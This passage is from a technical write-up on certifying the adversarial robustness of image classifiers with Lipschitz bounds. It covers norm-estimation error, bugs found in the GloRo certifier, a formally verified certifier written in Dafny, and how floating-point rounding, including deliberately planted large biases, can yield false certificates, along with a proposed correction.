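| 3.162, power iteration, no rounds | 1.030 | 4.35 |
| 3.246, power iteration, one round | 1.003 | 1.17 |
| 3.256, power iteration, two rounds | 1.0003 | 1.02 |
| 3.261, Gram iteration, two rounds | 0.9987 | 0.94 |

In the first row, a margin of 0.2 certifies a Euclidean radius of 0.033, not 0.141. The true constant may be lower than 4.35 if the layers do not align, but this isn't guaranteed. With Gram iteration, the error slightly reduces the slope, and the guarantee still holds.

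If the norms are too large, one can either divide each margin by the product of the actual norms or divide each matrix by its norm. With ReLU or GroupSort, the second option also requires dividing each bias by the product of all the norms up to and including its layer, which rescales the scores without changing any decision. If the biases are left unchanged, the decisions can change.

Orthonormal weights need extra Björck iterations at the end of training. After three iterations, the smaller singular value of the rescaled example matrix is 0.984. Fifty layers that each shrank a signal by this factor would reduce it to 0.45 of its original size. With a fourth iteration, the signal would keep 0.98 of its size. After the extra iterations, Anil and colleagues export a new network built from the corrected matrices, which runs as fast as an ordinary one because it no longer needs the iterations.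 The correction changes the scores, so accuracy and certified accuracy should be measured on the exported network.

LipNeXt needs a similar correction because its optimiser moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices using a truncated power series, and the truncation errors accumulate. A singular value decomposition at the end of each epoch resets every singular value to one. Omitting this reset lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%. The network also trains in bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the network's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

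Input normalization is easy to overlook. Many image classifiers first subtract the average pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. Dividing by 0.25 is a layer with norm 4, so a radius measured after this step is four times too large if read in pixel units.

### Comparing the bound with attacks

The true share of robust inputs lies between the share that the method certifies and the share that survives every attack tried, because a certificate proves that an input is robust and an attack that changes the decision within $\varepsilon$ disproves it. If such an attack succeeds on a certified input, the certificate is false. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses attacks in this way to measure how tight its bounds are for networks that label every pixel.

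The table gives this comparison for two small, fully connected ReLU networks. The MNIST figures come from Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, and the CIFAR-10 figures from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

| Test images | Radius | Certified | Undecided | Attack succeeds |
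|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 20.5% | 33.4% |

On MNIST, better bounds or stronger attacks could change whether an image is judged robust for fewer than 2% of images. Murray takes the wide gap on CIFAR-10 to suggest that the global Lipschitz bound is loose there. These networks used GloRo training, which encourages a small product of norms but does not fix each norm at one.

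Attacks can also expose errors in the certifier. Tobler and colleagues found three in the published GloRo software. The most serious was a mistake in how power iteration rescaled its vector, which affected layers with small weights. They took an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. These changes left the network's function essentially unchanged, but the software computed a tiny Lipschitz constant. It reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58, yet they found successful attacks on 8,682 of the certified images.

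The second error was that the software certified any input whose scores were all equal, although the margin is then zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. The third was that the software rounded the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights to zero.

To exclude such mistakes, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets its specification. The certifier computes norms by Gram iteration in exact fractions, and when it truncates these fractions, it adds a bound on the error. It then applies the pairwise margin test to each output. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices, including the inequality between the spectral and Frobenius norms.

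On MNIST, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of the test images, against 95.76% for the unverified software on the same network, and took about 8 milliseconds per image. The initial norm computation was slow because it used exact fractions, taking 20 minutes for a clothing-image network and many hours for CIFAR-10. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.0%, far below what convolutional Lipschitz networks reach.

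### Rounding in the network itself

Even a verified certifier's guarantee applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but deployed networks round after every operation. A rounded network is not Lipschitz. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. If a network adds 1,000,000 to a value and later subtracts it, 0.218 becomes 0.1875 and 0.219 becomes 0.25. Two inputs on either side of such a jump can be as close as the format allows, so no constant limits the ratio of output distance to input distance.

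A Lipschitz certificate usually understates the radius within which the prediction is stable, and this margin might be enough to cover rounding errors. Murray tested this on three of Tobler and colleagues' networks and found false certificates for all three by moving images very close to the decision boundary, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the usual radii found none.

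The certificates can be false if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz bound, so the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But 24 of the approved images had another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

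Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and bounds the rounding separately. For each competing class $i$, the test becomes

$$\text{computed margin over } i \;>\; L_{ti}\,\varepsilon + E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}},$$

where $L_{ti}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the two scores. $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the input itself, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every other input within $\varepsilon$. Both grow with the size of the numbers inside the network, so the test rejects all the false certificates found earlier. Running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic gives tighter values for these sizes and recovers some of the lost certificates.

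| Network | Certified accuracy, rounding ignored | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Murray attributes the loss on CIFAR-10 to the ratio between the length of the input and the radius, which is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for handwritten characters. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the permitted loss of margin grows with the radius. The network's size is not the cause, since a network of the same design lost less than one point on the characters. In 16-bit arithmetic, the worst-case errors are so large that the method certifies nothing.

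Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on its rounding error. For CIFAR-10, this cut the norm computation from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds, with results that agree to about ten digits. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it, so the program could still contain the kind of error found in GloRo's software.
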